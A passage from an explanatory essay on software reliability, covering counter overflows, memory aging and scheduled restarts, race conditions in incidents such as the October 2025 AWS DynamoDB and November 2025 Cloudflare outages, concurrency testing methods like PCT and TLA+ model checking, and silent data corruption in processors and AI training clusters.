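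People usually associate 49.7 days with Windows 95. Such a fault could get through testing partly because a test that begins with a fresh start has to run for seven weeks to reach it. As with the pump's day counter, testers can avoid the wait by starting the counter just below its limit.

An overflow does not always cause a failure. Suppose a program reads a millisecond counter at 4,294,967,000 and has to wait one second. It adds 1,000, passes the limit and gets 704. If it then waits until the counter is higher than 704, it stops waiting immediately because the counter is already higher. If it instead waits until the current value minus the starting value reaches 1,000, it waits the full second, provided the subtraction wraps around in the same way. Both versions behave identically for the first 49 days, and a reviewer could easily think they are equivalent.

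### How fast programs age

Recent measurements suggest aging is common but often slow. Santos and colleagues had language models write four web services, each in JavaScript, Python and Rust, and discarded any version that failed its functional tests. They sent a steady stream of requests to each of the twelve programs for 48 hours. Memory use rose significantly in eleven of them, by between 1.3 and 4.4 megabytes an hour. At the fastest rate, memory use would take about five months to grow by 16 gigabytes, the test machine's total memory. In seven of the twelve, responses also slowed and throughput fell. An earlier study, *Investigating Software Aging in LLM-Generated Software Systems* (2025), found that memory use grew in all its applications over 50 hours.

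Human programmers do no better on this evidence. For three of the services, Santos and colleagues ran the closest human-written Python program they could find, and memory grew faster in all three:

| Service | Written by a language model (megabytes an hour) | Written by people (megabytes an hour) |
|---|---|---|
| Image converter | 3.7 | 8.2 |
| Process monitor | 2.3 | 3.3 |
| Service availability checker | 2.8 | 5.0 |

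The human-written programs had different designs and libraries, so the table doesn't show that models write longer-lasting code. The rises in memory use also don't prove that the programs leaked memory, because the measurements covered the whole machine, including memory that the operating system uses to cache recently read files and can reclaim. A review of the process monitor's code found no clear mechanism that would retain data indefinitely, yet memory use rose in all three language versions.

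Cotroneo and Cukic (2026), in *Characterizing Software Aging in GPU-Based LLM Serving Systems*, measured the memory private to each program, which is stronger evidence of a leak. They studied servers that run a language model to answer requests. In six runs of 36 hours each, every server's private memory use grew, but by at most 157 kilobytes an hour, which would add up to about 110 megabytes in 30 days. Response times and error rates hardly changed, so users would have noticed almost nothing.

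The leak rate depended on the software around the model, which was the same on every server. Running on its own, vLLM, a widely used serving program, leaked 1.8 kilobytes an hour with its newer engine and 13 with its older one. Inside Nvidia's Triton server, the newer engine leaked 5.9 kilobytes an hour and the older one 157, so neither the engine nor Triton alone accounts for the gap between 1.8 and 157. The four setups also used three different releases of vLLM, and Cotroneo and Cukic ran each setup only once, so the exact rates could change in a repeat.

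Even a careful 36-hour measurement is weak evidence of what happens after several months. The newer vLLM engine's memory rose for a few hours and then levelled off, so extrapolating from those first hours would have overestimated its growth. In the worst case, memory stayed flat for long periods and then jumped by several megabytes, so a short measurement could have missed the leak. A simpler server leaked faster under light load than under heavy load, which suggests its memory growth depended more on elapsed time than on the number of requests. Sending more requests to speed up a test wouldn't reveal that kind of aging any sooner.

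### Choosing when to restart

Restarting a program discards whatever it held in memory, including accumulated state that a retry would mostly leave in place. Huang and colleagues proposed restarting servers when they are least busy, and restarting long calculations from a checkpoint, which is a saved copy of their progress. They described their experience with such restarts in several AT&T systems, including one that collected billing data.

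Restarting too often wastes working time, and restarting too rarely allows more crashes. Dohi and colleagues extend a model by Huang and colleagues in which a program starts in a healthy state and later enters one where it can fail. From then on, operators wait for a time T. If the program fails first they repair it, and otherwise they restart it. The average cost per unit of time is:

C(T) = [a × A × F(T) + r × R × (1 − F(T))] ÷ [H + A × F(T) + R × (1 − F(T)) + W(T)]

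F(T) is the chance that the program fails within time T. A is the average length of a repair and a is its cost per unit of time; R and r are the same quantities for a restart. H is the average time in the healthy state, and W(T) is the average time from entering the failure-prone state to either failing or restarting. The numerator is the expected cost of one cycle, and the denominator is its expected length.

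A simplified example shows how much the interval between planned restarts matters. A program's failure rate starts at zero and rises in proportion to its running time. Without restarts, it crashes after about 27 days on average. A crash causes 60 minutes of downtime, and a planned restart causes 2 minutes.

| Restart interval | Average downtime per day |
|---|---|
| 1 day | 2.07 minutes |
| 6 days | 0.72 minutes |
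| 30 days | 1.73 minutes |
| Never | 2.26 minutes |

Restarting every day is almost as bad as never restarting, and six days is the best whole number.

This calculation works only if the failure rate rises. If the rate is constant, a program that has run for a month is no more likely to fail in the next hour than one that has just started, so a planned restart gains nothing. The model of Dohi and colleagues also includes a healthy period, during which the program cannot fail. If the failure rate is constant after that period, the best policy in their model is either to restart as soon as the period ends or never to restart. *A workload-based analysis of software aging, and rejuvenation* gives a mathematical reason to expect the failure rate to rise in programs that leak. In its model, the rate increases as leaks accumulate, but settles towards a constant if there are no leaks.

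Operators seldom know the function F, and they can't learn it from a program that they always restart before it fails. Dohi and colleagues therefore estimate the best restart interval directly from a sample of observed failure times, without assuming a particular formula for F. Their method still requires letting the program fail often enough to provide that sample, which is hard to justify for an aircraft or a missile battery.

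Choosing when to restart a system is easier when its failure threshold is known. Sağlam (2016), in *Deadly Round-Off Error*, suggests that Patriot could have forced a restart after 15 hours, when the shift would have been about 37.5%, and warned its operators two hours ahead so they could pick a safer moment. He adds that engineers would first have had to test how well the system tracked targets with a shift of that size. Each restart would also have put the battery out of action for a minute or more.

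### Crash-only software and what survives a restart

Candea and Armando Fox extended the idea of restarting in 2003 with what they called crash-only software. Such a program handles a failure just by restarting, and it recovers through the same code it uses for a normal start. Developers therefore test the recovery code every time they start the program, unlike the error handlers that Yuan and colleagues studied.

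A crash-only program has to save important changes soon after it makes them, because it may stop at any moment. Its developers can also divide it into parts that restart separately. Candea and his collaborators tried this on an internet auction application and found that restarting only the faulty part fixed most of the failures that a full restart fixed. It also reduced recovery time and the amount of work lost by about a factor of ten.

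Restarting does not remove the fault. After a restart, the Patriot clock would have started drifting again from zero, and the 787's counters would have begun another 248-day count. This may be acceptable as long as operators restart on schedule, but safety then depends on people remembering a rule that has no visible purpose on most days.

A restart also does not clear anything the program has saved outside its memory. In the availability checkers that Santos and colleagues studied, the JavaScript and Python versions kept their growing lists of services in a database, so the lists would be just as long after a restart. The image converter's abandoned files would stay on the disk unless something else deleted them.

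Corrupted data is worse, because a restarted program may reload it and treat it as correct. If the ticket machine in the hospital waiting room saves the wrong weekday to disk, it will load the wrong weekday each time someone switches it on. Crash-only design can add to this problem, because a program that saves its state more promptly loses less work in a crash but is more likely to save an error before anyone notices it. Someone then has to find and correct the damaged records, or restore a copy from before the error and lose the valid changes made since.

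## Concurrency and the order of events

Two processes can corrupt a record they share even if each works correctly on its own. This is a risk of concurrency, where several processes take steps during the same period. Someone who knows the code, the state and every external input still can't predict the result without knowing the order of those steps.

### A lost update

Suppose two processes count visitors to a website, and the shared total is 5. To count a visitor, a process reads the total, adds 1 to its own copy and writes the copy back. Two visitors arrive at almost the same moment:

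| Step | Process A | Process B | Shared total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | reads 5 | | 5 |
| 2 | | reads 5 | 5 |
| 3 | adds 1, gets 6 | | 5 |
| 4 | | adds 1, gets 6 | 5 |
| 5 | writes 6 | | 6 |
| 6 | | writes 6 | 6 |

The total should be 7, but process B has overwritten A's update. A particular order of the steps is called an interleaving, and this fault is a race condition because it occurs in some interleavings but not others.

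These six steps can interleave in 20 ways if each process keeps its own steps in order. The total is 7 in the 2 interleavings where one process finishes before the other starts, and 6 in the other 18.

On a real machine the failure is much rarer than 18 in 20, because some interleavings are far more likely than others. Suppose the three steps together take a millionth of a second, and each process counts one visitor a second on average, at random moments. The two processes then overlap about twice in a million seconds, or once every 5.8 days. If each counts ten visitors a second, they overlap 100 times as often, about every 83 minutes. A test with a tenth of the real traffic would show a hundredth of the failures in the same time.

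A lock prevents the lost update by making B wait until A has written its result. But locks slow a program down, and they can cause a deadlock. If A holds one lock and waits for a second, while B holds the second and waits for the first, neither can ever continue.

### Counting the interleavings

The number of interleavings is:

(sum of all steps)! ÷ (product of each process's steps!)

The numerator counts every possible order of the steps. The denominator removes the orders that would shuffle a process's own steps.

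| Processes | Steps in each | Interleavings | Time to test them all at a million a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 20 | 0.00002 seconds |
| 2 | 10 | 184,756 | 0.18 seconds |
| 3 | 10 | about 5.55 trillion | 64 days |

Real processes take millions of steps, and testers would have to repeat the exercise for every set of inputs.

Threads are sequential processes that share memory. *The Problem with Threads* (Lee, 2006) uses a state machine to explain why they make programs hard to predict. When a program has one thread, the current state determines the next instruction, but when it has two, either thread may supply that instruction, and neither thread's code determines which. Lee therefore calls threads "wildly nondeterministic".

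The order of events depends largely on the scheduler, the part of the operating system that decides which thread runs when. Its decisions can count as inputs, like clock readings, but nobody knows them in advance and few systems record them.

Concurrency also makes it harder to judge whether a change to the code is safe. A programmer might replace "add 2 to x" with two separate steps that each add 1 to x. In a program with one thread, both versions give the same final result. But if another thread can read x between the two additions, it may see a value the original never produced. Lee concludes that with threads there is no useful theory of when two programs are equivalent, because the answer depends on every other thread that might run.

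### The AWS outage of October 2025

At 11:48 p.m. Pacific time on 19 October 2025, programs lost the ability to open new connections to DynamoDB in the Northern Virginia region of Amazon Web Services (AWS). DynamoDB is a database service from AWS, which rents computing and storage to other companies. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* traces the failure to a race condition in the software that manages DynamoDB's DNS records, which map the service's name to the addresses of machines that can answer.

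Two kinds of component keep these records up to date. The planner monitors the load balancers, which spread incoming traffic across servers, and regularly produces a new plan for dividing traffic among the load balancers. Enactors apply the plans to the DNS records. AWS runs three enactors independently in separate locations so that updates continue if one fails.

An enactor follows these rules:

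1. Take the latest plan and check once that it is newer than the last plan applied.
2. Go through the service's endpoints, the names at which programs reach it, and apply the plan to each. If another enactor is updating the same endpoint, try again.
3. After finishing, delete any plans that are much older than the one just applied.

On 19 October, one enactor needed unusually long to get through its list. The table shows what happened to the record for DynamoDB's main regional endpoint, with invented plan numbers:

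| Event | Plan in the DNS record |
|---|---|
| Enactor A takes plan 10 and checks that it is newer than plan 9 | 9 |
| Delays hold up enactor A while the planner produces plans 11 to 30 | 9 |
| Enactor B takes plan 30, checks it and applies it to every endpoint | 30 |
| Enactor A reaches the DynamoDB endpoint and applies plan 10 | 10 |
| Enactor B deletes the plans much older than 30, including plan 10 | empty |

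Deleting plan 10 removed every address for the endpoint. It also left the system in an inconsistent state that prevented every enactor from applying later plans, so the automation could not repair the record. Engineers identified the DNS problem at 12:38 a.m. and restored the records by 2:25 a.m. Customers could connect again by 2:40 a.m., as old copies of the record expired.

Each component had followed its rules. Enactor A's check was correct when A made it, but out of date by the time A wrote to the record. This resembles the lost update, in which process B writes a total based on a number that is no longer current. AWS protected each write with a transaction, which stops two enactors from changing the same endpoint at once, but the check happened before the transaction. If the transaction had also compared the two plans, it would presumably have rejected plan 10.

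The exact order mattered too. If A had written plan 10 just before B reached the same endpoint, B would have replaced it with plan 30 and the clean-up would have been harmless. The race was possible only because AWS ran several enactors so that the failure of one would not stop all updates.

Restoring the DNS records did not end the outage. A manager program in EC2, the AWS service that rents out virtual servers, keeps a lease on each physical machine and renews it every few minutes. Renewal depended on DynamoDB, so leases had been expiring since 11:48 p.m. Virtual servers already running kept working, but EC2 could not place new ones on a machine without a lease.

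When DynamoDB came back, the manager tried to renew leases on a very large number of machines. The work took so long that attempts timed out before they finished, and each timeout added another attempt to the queue. AWS calls this self-sustaining overload "congestive collapse". It had no established procedure for recovering from it. At 4:14 a.m. engineers began limiting new work and restarting some of the manager's hosts, which emptied those hosts' queues. The manager had re-established all the leases by 5:28 a.m.

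A backlog of network settings then left new virtual servers without working connections. Another service's health checks failed on these servers, which took healthy capacity out of use. Most services had recovered by 2:20 p.m., more than fourteen hours after the DNS failure began, though the DNS failure itself lasted less than three hours. AWS switched off the planner and enactors worldwide until it could fix the race condition. It calls the fault "latent" but doesn't say how long it had been there.

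### Faults that stay hidden

A race condition also disabled alarm software in the Ohio control room of the utility FirstEnergy during the North American blackout of 14 August 2003, which left 50 million people without power. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Task Force Reports on Failures Behind Blackout*, the alarm failure left operators unaware that three high-voltage lines had gone out of service after touching trees.

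The software, made by General Electric, was widely used. Electricity Forum's *Software bug contributed to blackout* quotes a FirstEnergy spokesman who said that the fault "had never evidenced itself until that day". *Tracking the Blackout bug* (Poulsen, 2004; also published by The Register, 2004) explains that two processes in the four-million-line program had competed for the same data structure, and that the fault could cause a failure only within a window of milliseconds. Engineers reproduced the crash by adding delays to the code, which widened the window, while feeding alarms to the program. They identified the fault about eight weeks after the blackout.

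The fault was only one contributor to the blackout. NERC's *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004), the final report of the body responsible for the grid's reliability, attributes the blackout to people's decisions and failures to act, including poor control of trees near power lines. It rejects the explanation that events such as the failure of the alarm processor caused the blackout. A working alarm would have given the operators a chance to respond, but it wouldn't have guaranteed that they did.

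Lee's project shows that careful testing can also miss such faults. In 2000 his group at Berkeley began writing the core of Ptolemy II, a program for modelling concurrent systems. Concurrency experts reviewed the code. The group's tests executed every line of the relevant part and ran every night on a machine with two processors. Many people also used the program, but no problem appeared until the code deadlocked on 26 April 2004.

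Tests can execute every line of a program while covering few of its possible interleavings. For example, if a test lets one visitor-counting process finish before the other starts, it executes every line of the counter but covers only one of its 20 interleavings.

Reviews can miss these faults because even short pieces of concurrent code are hard to reason about. Lee gives the example of an object that stores a value and notifies a list of listeners whenever the value changes:

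- Without locks, one thread can add a listener while another is going through the list, which will probably crash the program.
- If the programmer puts a lock around both operations, a listener may wait for another lock whose holder is itself waiting to add a listener. That is a deadlock.
- If the program copies the list under the lock and sends the notifications afterwards, the deadlock disappears. But two threads may set the value to 1 and then 2 and send their notifications in the opposite order. The listeners then end up with 1, although the stored value is 2.

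Lee recalls in slides for a talk that a review of Ptolemy found code that was not thread-safe, and that the group fixed it with locks. Three days later, a user in Germany reported a deadlock.

Lee suspected in 2006 that most multithreaded programs contained many such faults, and that they did little harm only because computers of the time ran few things in parallel. He predicted that more parallel processors and more multithreaded programming would make the next generation of computers "nearly unusable". Computers with several processor cores have since become standard and remain usable, so that forecast was too pessimistic. His weaker conclusion, that testing may never reveal all the problems in complicated multithreaded code, has held up better.

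### How few steps most concurrency faults need

In *Learning from Mistakes*, Lu, Park and colleagues (2008) studied 105 concurrency faults in four large programs: the MySQL database, the Apache web server, the Mozilla browser suite and the OpenOffice office suite. For each fault, they looked for the smallest set of steps whose order guarantees the failure, whatever the order of the other steps.

Of 105 concurrency faults studied, 101 needed no more than two threads to occur, although a server may run hundreds. About 92% depended on the order of at most four operations, such as reading a variable or taking a lock. Heavy traffic still makes these failures more likely, because it creates more chances for two threads to run their operations in the wrong order.

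Lu and colleagues counted 74 faults that did not involve deadlock, and all but two belonged to at least one of these types:

- In an atomicity violation, a programmer assumes that nothing will interrupt a group of steps. A MySQL thread checked that a value existed and then printed it, but another thread could erase the value in between and crash the server.
- In an order violation, a programmer assumes that one step will come before another. A Mozilla thread started a second thread and then stored a reference to it. If the second thread was quick, it used the reference before the first had stored it.

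These results suggest that testers can concentrate on small groups of steps, much as Kuhn and colleagues recommend testing small combinations of inputs. Two processes of 50 steps each have about 10^29 interleavings, but only about 3.9 million groups of four steps. A single run also fixes the order within every group at once. Forcing a particular order is hard, because the tester has to control the program's inputs and many other steps.

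The sample probably makes concurrency faults look simpler than they are. Lu and colleagues searched bug databases for words such as "race" and "deadlock", then chose reports that clearly described the cause and included a fix. Their study, like the one by Yuan and colleagues, therefore left out faults that nobody could explain. Even so, 73% of the non-deadlock faults needed a fix other than adding or changing a lock, and many of the programmers' first fixes were wrong.

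*A Comprehensive Study of Concurrency Bugs in the Linux Kernel* (Gong, Lin and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in the core of the Linux operating system. Of 200 faults that developers fixed between 2019 and mid-2023, 98.5% needed no more than two threads to occur. But that figure doesn't count interrupts, the signals from devices that make a processor pause its current work and run other code. In 27.5% of cases, the failure occurred only if an interrupt arrived at the wrong moment. Even a single thread can deadlock if the interrupt's code needs a lock that the paused thread holds.

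Hardware can also produce outcomes that no interleaving of instructions would. Gong and colleagues describe a fault in which each processor marks itself as done, then checks whether all the others are done and resets a timer if they are. Under any interleaving, the last processor to mark itself should find all the others marked. On PowerPC processors, however, a mark can take time to become visible to the other processors, so two processors can each find another still unmarked, and neither resets the timer.

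Gong and colleagues found that the 104 concurrency faults with a known origin lasted an average of 1,258 days between their introduction and their fix. The average for kernel faults of all kinds was 765 days. Only 7.5% of the 200 concurrency faults came with instructions or a program for reproducing them, and 45% could not occur in the virtual machines used by the main automated testing service because they depended on other hardware. Gong and colleagues relied on developers' records and did not reproduce the faults themselves.

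### Random scheduling with a guarantee

If most faults depend on only a few steps, a tester can choose random schedules that favour small sets of ordering constraints. Burckhardt, Kothari and colleagues (2010), in *A Randomized Scheduler with Probabilistic Guarantees of Finding Bugs*, call their version probabilistic concurrency testing (PCT). They define a fault's depth, d, as the smallest number of ordering constraints that guarantees the failure. For a program with at most n threads and k steps in total, one run of PCT finds a fault of depth d with probability at least:

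1 ÷ (n × k^(d−1))

PCT gives every thread a random priority and always runs the highest-priority thread that isn't blocked. It also picks d−1 random steps, called change points. When a thread reaches a change point, PCT lowers its priority below the other threads' starting priorities.

Suppose a failure of depth 1 occurs if a step in thread A comes before a step in thread B. If B has the lowest priority, it runs only when every other thread has finished or is waiting, so A's step comes first. The chance that B has the lowest of n random priorities is 1/n.

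The MySQL fault has depth 2. The printing thread has to check the value before the erasing thread removes it, and the erasing thread has to remove it before the printing thread uses it. PCT finds the fault if it makes two choices correctly:

1. The erasing thread starts with the lowest priority, so the check comes first. The chance is 1/n.
2. The single change point falls just after the check. The printing thread drops to the bottom, the other thread erases the value, and the printing thread then tries to use it. The chance of picking that step is 1/k.

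PCT makes these choices independently, so the probabilities multiply to 1/(n × k). Each further constraint needs one more change point at the right step, which adds another factor of 1/k. Burckhardt and colleagues prove that the bound still holds when threads block one another or take different branches through the code.

A scheduler that chose between two threads by tossing a coin at every step would do much worse than PCT on some simple faults. If a fault appears only when one thread completes 20 steps before the other takes its first, the coin has to pick that thread 20 times in a row, a chance of about one in a million. PCT triggers the fault half the time, because it only has to give the right thread the higher priority.

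The guarantee weakens quickly as depth increases. For a program with 2 threads and 1,000 steps:

| Depth | Guaranteed chance per run | Runs for a 95% chance of finding the fault |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 2 | 5 |
| 2 | 1 in 2,000 | about 6,000 |
| 3 | 1 in 2,000,000 | about 6 million |

Burckhardt and colleagues ran several programs with known faults a million times each. They compared PCT with running the programs under heavy load and with inserting random delays. The table gives the share of runs that triggered the fault:

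| Program | Depth | Heavy load | Random delays | PCT, measured | PCT, guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barnes (scientific benchmark) | 1 | 0.74% | 1.0% | 49.2% | 50% |
| Pbzip2 (file compression) | 2 | 0% | 0% | 70.1% | 0.01% |
| Work-stealing queue | 2 | 0% | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.03% |
| Dryad (distributed computing) | 2 | 0% | 0% | 16.4% | 0.002% |

PCT usually does better than its guarantee because a change point at any of many steps can often expose the bug. The result for Barnes is slightly below the guarantee, which applies to the idealised algorithm. This may be because the working version sometimes lowers the priority of a thread that seems stuck.

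PCT slows a program down by a factor of two or three, and testers still have to supply inputs that can trigger the fault. Its guaranteed chance of finding a fault also becomes very small for deep faults in large programs. Burckhardt and colleagues found a new fault in Mozilla by searching at depth 1. Their test involved 12 threads and about 3 million relevant steps, so the guaranteed chance of finding a fault of depth 2 would have been one in 36 million per run.

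### Recording and replaying a run

Finding a bad interleaving helps less if developers can't reproduce it. A record-and-replay tool logs everything that could make a second run differ from the first, such as clock readings, incoming messages and switches between threads. During replay, it repeats these events at the same points, so a developer can run the failure repeatedly and stop at any step.

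The main overhead in recording a program's run comes from logging the order in which threads on different processors use shared memory. The debugging tool rr, originally developed at Mozilla, avoids this by running all of a program's threads on one processor core. Suppose a program accesses memory a billion times a second but switches threads only 1,000 times a second. On one core, a log of the switches is enough to determine the order of the accesses. However, the program can no longer do several things at once, which is a serious drawback for a busy server.

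Recording captures only the run that took place, and only if someone switched it on beforehand. It can also change the program's timing enough that the failure stops occurring, as with Gray's Heisenbugs. Failures like the PowerPC timer fault cannot occur when the program runs on one core, so a recording made that way will not capture them. A recording of one server contains the messages it received from other servers, but not why they sent them.

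### Simulating a whole system

Deterministic simulation testing lets developers control the order of events. They run the code for all their servers in a single process and replace the real network, disks and clocks with simulated ones. A pseudo-random number generator determines which event comes next, how long each message takes and which machines fail. A developer with the same version of the code and the generator's starting value, or seed, can therefore repeat a failed run exactly.

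FoundationDB, a database that spreads data across many machines, is the best-known example of software designed to run in such a simulator. TigerBeetle, a newer database for financial transactions, uses the same approach. Antithesis, a company founded by former FoundationDB engineers, instead runs its customers' software inside a deterministic virtual machine, so they don't have to rewrite it to run in a simulator.

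Simulators can make rare conditions common. Suppose a simulated version of the AWS system delays one enactor for a long time in 1 run out of 1,000, and the timing of the late write produces the empty record in 1 of every 100 such runs. The empty record then appears about once in 100,000 runs. At 100 runs a second, testers would see it after about 17 minutes on average. A simulated clock can also jump straight to the next event, so a run that covers hours of waiting may take less than a second.

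Without a product like the one Antithesis sells, developers have to route every clock reading, random number and network message through code that the simulator can replace. This is much easier in a new program than in an old one that relies on other people's libraries. The simulation also covers only the failures its developers thought to include, so the tests will miss what happens when a real disk corrupts data in a way the simulated disk never does. Even a long series of runs samples a tiny share of the possible orders of events, and each run needs a check that recognises wrong behaviour. Testers who checked only that the enactors finished their work might not notice the empty DNS record.

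### Checking every state of a small model

TLA+, a language created by the computer scientist Leslie Lamport, lets engineers describe a system's possible states and the steps between them. A program called a model checker starts from the initial state and follows every permitted step, checking a chosen property in each state it reaches. If the property fails, the checker prints a sequence of steps that leads to the failure.

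Checking every state is often feasible when testing every interleaving isn't, because many interleavings pass through the same states. A process with ten steps can be at any of 11 positions, from not started to finished. Three such processes have 11 × 11 × 11 = 1,331 combinations of positions but 5.55 trillion interleavings. Stored data multiplies the number of states, so adding ten on/off variables could raise it to about 1.4 million. This growth, often called state explosion, usually limits engineers to models with a few processes and a few possible values.

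A small model could have revealed the AWS race. It would need two enactors, a few plans, the clean-up and the property that the DNS record is never empty. It would not need to represent delays explicitly, because the model checker also explores cases where enactor A does nothing while B takes many steps. Amazon's engineers have used TLA+ for years on parts of DynamoDB and other services, but AWS does not say whether anyone had modelled the DNS automation.

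Engineers have to write the model by hand, and they check the model instead of the code that runs. If the model repeats the check at every write but the code makes it only once, the checker will find no problem. If the model leaves out the clean-up, the checker might show that an old plan can replace a new one, but not that the record can end up empty. A property that holds for two enactors and four plans could also fail with more of either. A full proof of correctness could cover any number of them, but it usually takes much more work.

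### Making the result independent of the order

Lee recommends designing programs so that most interleavings can't affect the result. One example he gives is a process network, in which processes share no memory and send data through queues. A process that tries to read from an empty queue has to wait. Gilles Kahn showed that the results of such a network don't depend on how fast each process runs.

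The two visitor-counting processes could each send a 1 to their own queue instead of changing the total. Only a third process would change the total, reading from the first queue and then the second. The total would always end at 7, whichever message arrived first. But if the first queue stayed empty, the third process would wait and leave the messages in the second queue uncounted.

In some programs, the order in which requests arrive has to matter. If two customers try to buy the last concert ticket, the seller wants to serve whichever request arrives first. Lee wants programmers to mark the parts of a program where order matters explicitly and keep everything else deterministic. Most programmers have kept using threads, which Lee attributes partly to their attachment to established languages. He proposes keeping those languages for the individual processes and using a separate language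 to describe how the processes exchange data.

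## Inputs that come from the program's environment

A process network's results depend on what arrives from outside, even though they don't depend on how fast its processes run. Besides users' requests, these inputs include many things that specifications mostly leave out. A clock may jump, an administrator may change a setting, a table may grow larger than any size tested, or a message may arrive late. Hardware can produce wrong results, and other software can change the format of its replies. Users also change their habits, as the Army did when it kept Patriot batteries running for days. With some language models, even other people's traffic on the same server can affect an answer.

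### Closed programs and open systems

A closed program, such as one that reads a file of numbers and prints their sum, has all its inputs before it starts. Anyone who has the program, the file and a working computer can find the answer in advance. An open system keeps receiving inputs while it runs, and the set of things that can affect it changes over time.

The hospital's ticket machine is open because it reads a clock. Suppose the hospital connects it to a time server, which corrects the clock over the network. Late one Monday the clock is a few seconds fast, and the correction arrives just before midnight:

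| Clock reading when a visitor presses the button | State before | State after |
|---|---|---|
| Tuesday 00:00:01 (fast) | 41, Monday | 1, Tuesday |
| Monday 23:59:59 (corrected) | 1, Tuesday | 1, Monday |
| Tuesday 00:00:03 | 1, Monday | 1, Tuesday |

Three visitors now hold ticket 1. The machine followed its rule each time, and nobody changed its code.

A forecaster could extend the system's boundary to include the time server. The server's clock then counts as state, but the server has its own inputs, including the network and the staff who maintain it. The boundary can also move without the forecaster knowing, for instance when the hospital switches to a different time server.

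### The Cloudflare outage of November 2025

Cloudflare's network carries traffic between websites and their visitors. One of its services scores each request by how likely it is to come from a bot. The scoring model reads a list of traits, called features, from a file. A database query regenerates this file every five minutes, and Cloudflare sends each new version to every machine in its network.

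Cloudflare (2025) gives this account of what went wrong on 18 November:

1. At 11:05 UTC, engineers changed the database's permissions so that users could see the details of a second, underlying set of tables.
2. The query asked for the columns of a table without saying which database it meant. It had always received one set of columns, but now it received duplicates from the underlying tables.
3. The file grew to more than 200 features. The proxy, the program that routes traffic, had reserved memory for only 200, which seemed ample because about 60 were in use.
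4. The proxy detected that the file was too big, but its code didn't handle the error. It crashed, and visitors saw error pages.

Cloudflare says the change more than doubled the number of rows, but the number of features more than tripled, from about 60 to over 200. The company does not explain the difference.

An older version of the proxy, which some customers still used, gave every request a bot score of zero instead of returning errors. Websites with rules to block bots would therefore have turned away many real visitors.

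The failure came and went because Cloudflare was introducing the new permissions gradually across a database cluster. The query produced a bad file only if it ran on an updated part of the cluster. If a third of the cluster had been updated, and the query was equally likely to run anywhere, about one file in three would be bad. Each good file let the network recover until a bad one replaced it.

Engineers first suspected an attack, since an internal error doesn't usually come and go like this. Cloudflare's status page, which the company hosts outside its own network, went down at the same time, but that turned out to be a coincidence. Eventually the whole cluster had the new permissions and every file was bad. Engineers stopped producing new files and restored an old one, which got most traffic flowing by 14:30.

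The file's quality seemed random because it depended on which machine answered the query. Anyone who knew which machine would answer could have predicted whether the next file would be good, but they would first have had to connect a traffic failure with a change to database permissions.

*How Systems Really Fail, Part I*, an essay by softwarefrontier, argues that every component behaved as designed and that unwritten assumptions between components caused the outage. This is a fair description of the database, but it is less convincing for the proxy, which crashed on an error it had already detected, as did many of the systems that Yuan and colleagues studied.

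### The CrowdStrike crash of July 2024

CrowdStrike's security software includes a component called the sensor, which runs in the core of Windows, where a crash brings down the whole computer. The company can change what the sensor looks for by sending it files of matching rules, without changing the sensor's code. On 19 July 2024, one of these files sent more than 8 million Windows systems into repeated restarts, according to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage*.

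According to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), the cause was a mismatch in the number of input fields. In February the company had added a new type of rule for detecting attacks that abuse the channels through which Windows processes communicate. The rule type's definition listed 21 input fields, but the sensor's code supplied only 20.

A rule can contain a wildcard, which matches any value, for any field. All the rules before 19 July had a wildcard for the 21st field, so the sensor never needed to read it. One of the new rules required a specific pattern there. The sensor tried to read a 21st value, went past the end of its list of 20 and crashed Windows.

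The fault survived several kinds of checking:

- All 12 of the automated test cases had a wildcard in the 21st field.
- A stress test and several earlier releases of rules caused no trouble.
- A separate program checked the new rules against the definition. The definition called for 21 fields, so the rules passed.

This failure needed only one condition, in the terms NIST's researchers used. Tests with a specific pattern in each field would have found it, and CrowdStrike has since added them. Months of trouble-free use provided no evidence about the 21st field because no rule had used it.

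CrowdStrike stresses that the file was "configuration data" and not code. This difference matters for certification, because Microsoft's programme covers each new version of the sensor, tested with the rule files available at that time, while later files reach customers without a new certification. The difference does little to help predict the sensor's behaviour, because the rules determine which of the sensor's instructions run and on what values. A customer who kept the same version of the sensor could still have received the file that crashed it.

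CrowdStrike now sends new rules to a small group of machines before releasing them more widely. That would catch a crash that happens within minutes, but not a failure like the Boeing 787's, which takes 248 days to appear.

### Processors that calculate wrongly

The rule f in the state-machine model describes what a working processor does. But a processor with silent data corruption sometimes produces a wrong result without signaling an error, and the program continues with that result. Earlier research focused on radiation, which can flip a bit at random. The errors that Meta and Google reported in 2021 came from defects in particular chips.

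*Silent Data Corruptions at Scale* (Dixit et al., 2021) describes a case at Facebook, now Meta, in which files went missing from a database. Before decompressing a file, the software calculated its size and skipped the file if the size was zero. On one machine, the calculation sometimes returned zero for files that weren't empty, and the machine's logs showed no sign of a problem.

The failure looked random while the software ran on many cores. When engineers ran it on one particular core, number 59, it became consistent:

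| Calculation | Correct whole-number part | Result on core 59 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1^52 | 142 | 142 |
| 1.1^53 | 156 | 0 |
| 1.1^68 | 652 | 0 |
| 1.1^78 | 1,692 | 1,692 |

This core was deterministic, since it made the same mistake every time. But nobody could have predicted the mistake from the code, and a test that tried only 1.1^52 would have passed. Dixit and colleagues found hundreds of processors with silent errors by testing hundreds of thousands of machines.

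Hochschild, Turner and colleagues (2021) report in *Cores that don't count* that Google engineers found a few defective cores, which they called "mercurial", for every several thousand machines. Some of the defects affect specific components of a processor, so a small change to a program can greatly change how reliably it runs. A programmer who replaces one instruction with an equivalent one may unknowingly make the program start or stop using the defective circuit.

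VentureBeat's *How Meta detects and mitigates silent errors* gives Meta's rate of silent errors as one in a thousand silicon devices. If each device independently has that chance of being defective, the chance that a job uses at least one defective device is 0.1% on one device and 63% on 1,000, and it is practically certain on 16,000.

### Silent errors in AI training

Companies train large language models on thousands of graphics processors (GPUs) or similar chips, which repeatedly adjust the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output. The chips exchange results during training, so a wrong number on one chip can spread to the others.

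*Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (Ma, Pei and colleagues, 2025) cites two of the reported rates from model developers' own accounts. The third comes from *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale* (Lei, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), which counted incidents at ByteDance over 35 million GPU-hours.

| Training | Reported events | Average interval if scaled to 10,000 GPUs |
|---|---|---|
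| Meta's Llama 3, about 16,000 GPUs | 6 interruptions in 54 days | 14 days |
| ByteDance's models | 18 incidents in 35 million GPU-hours | 8 days |
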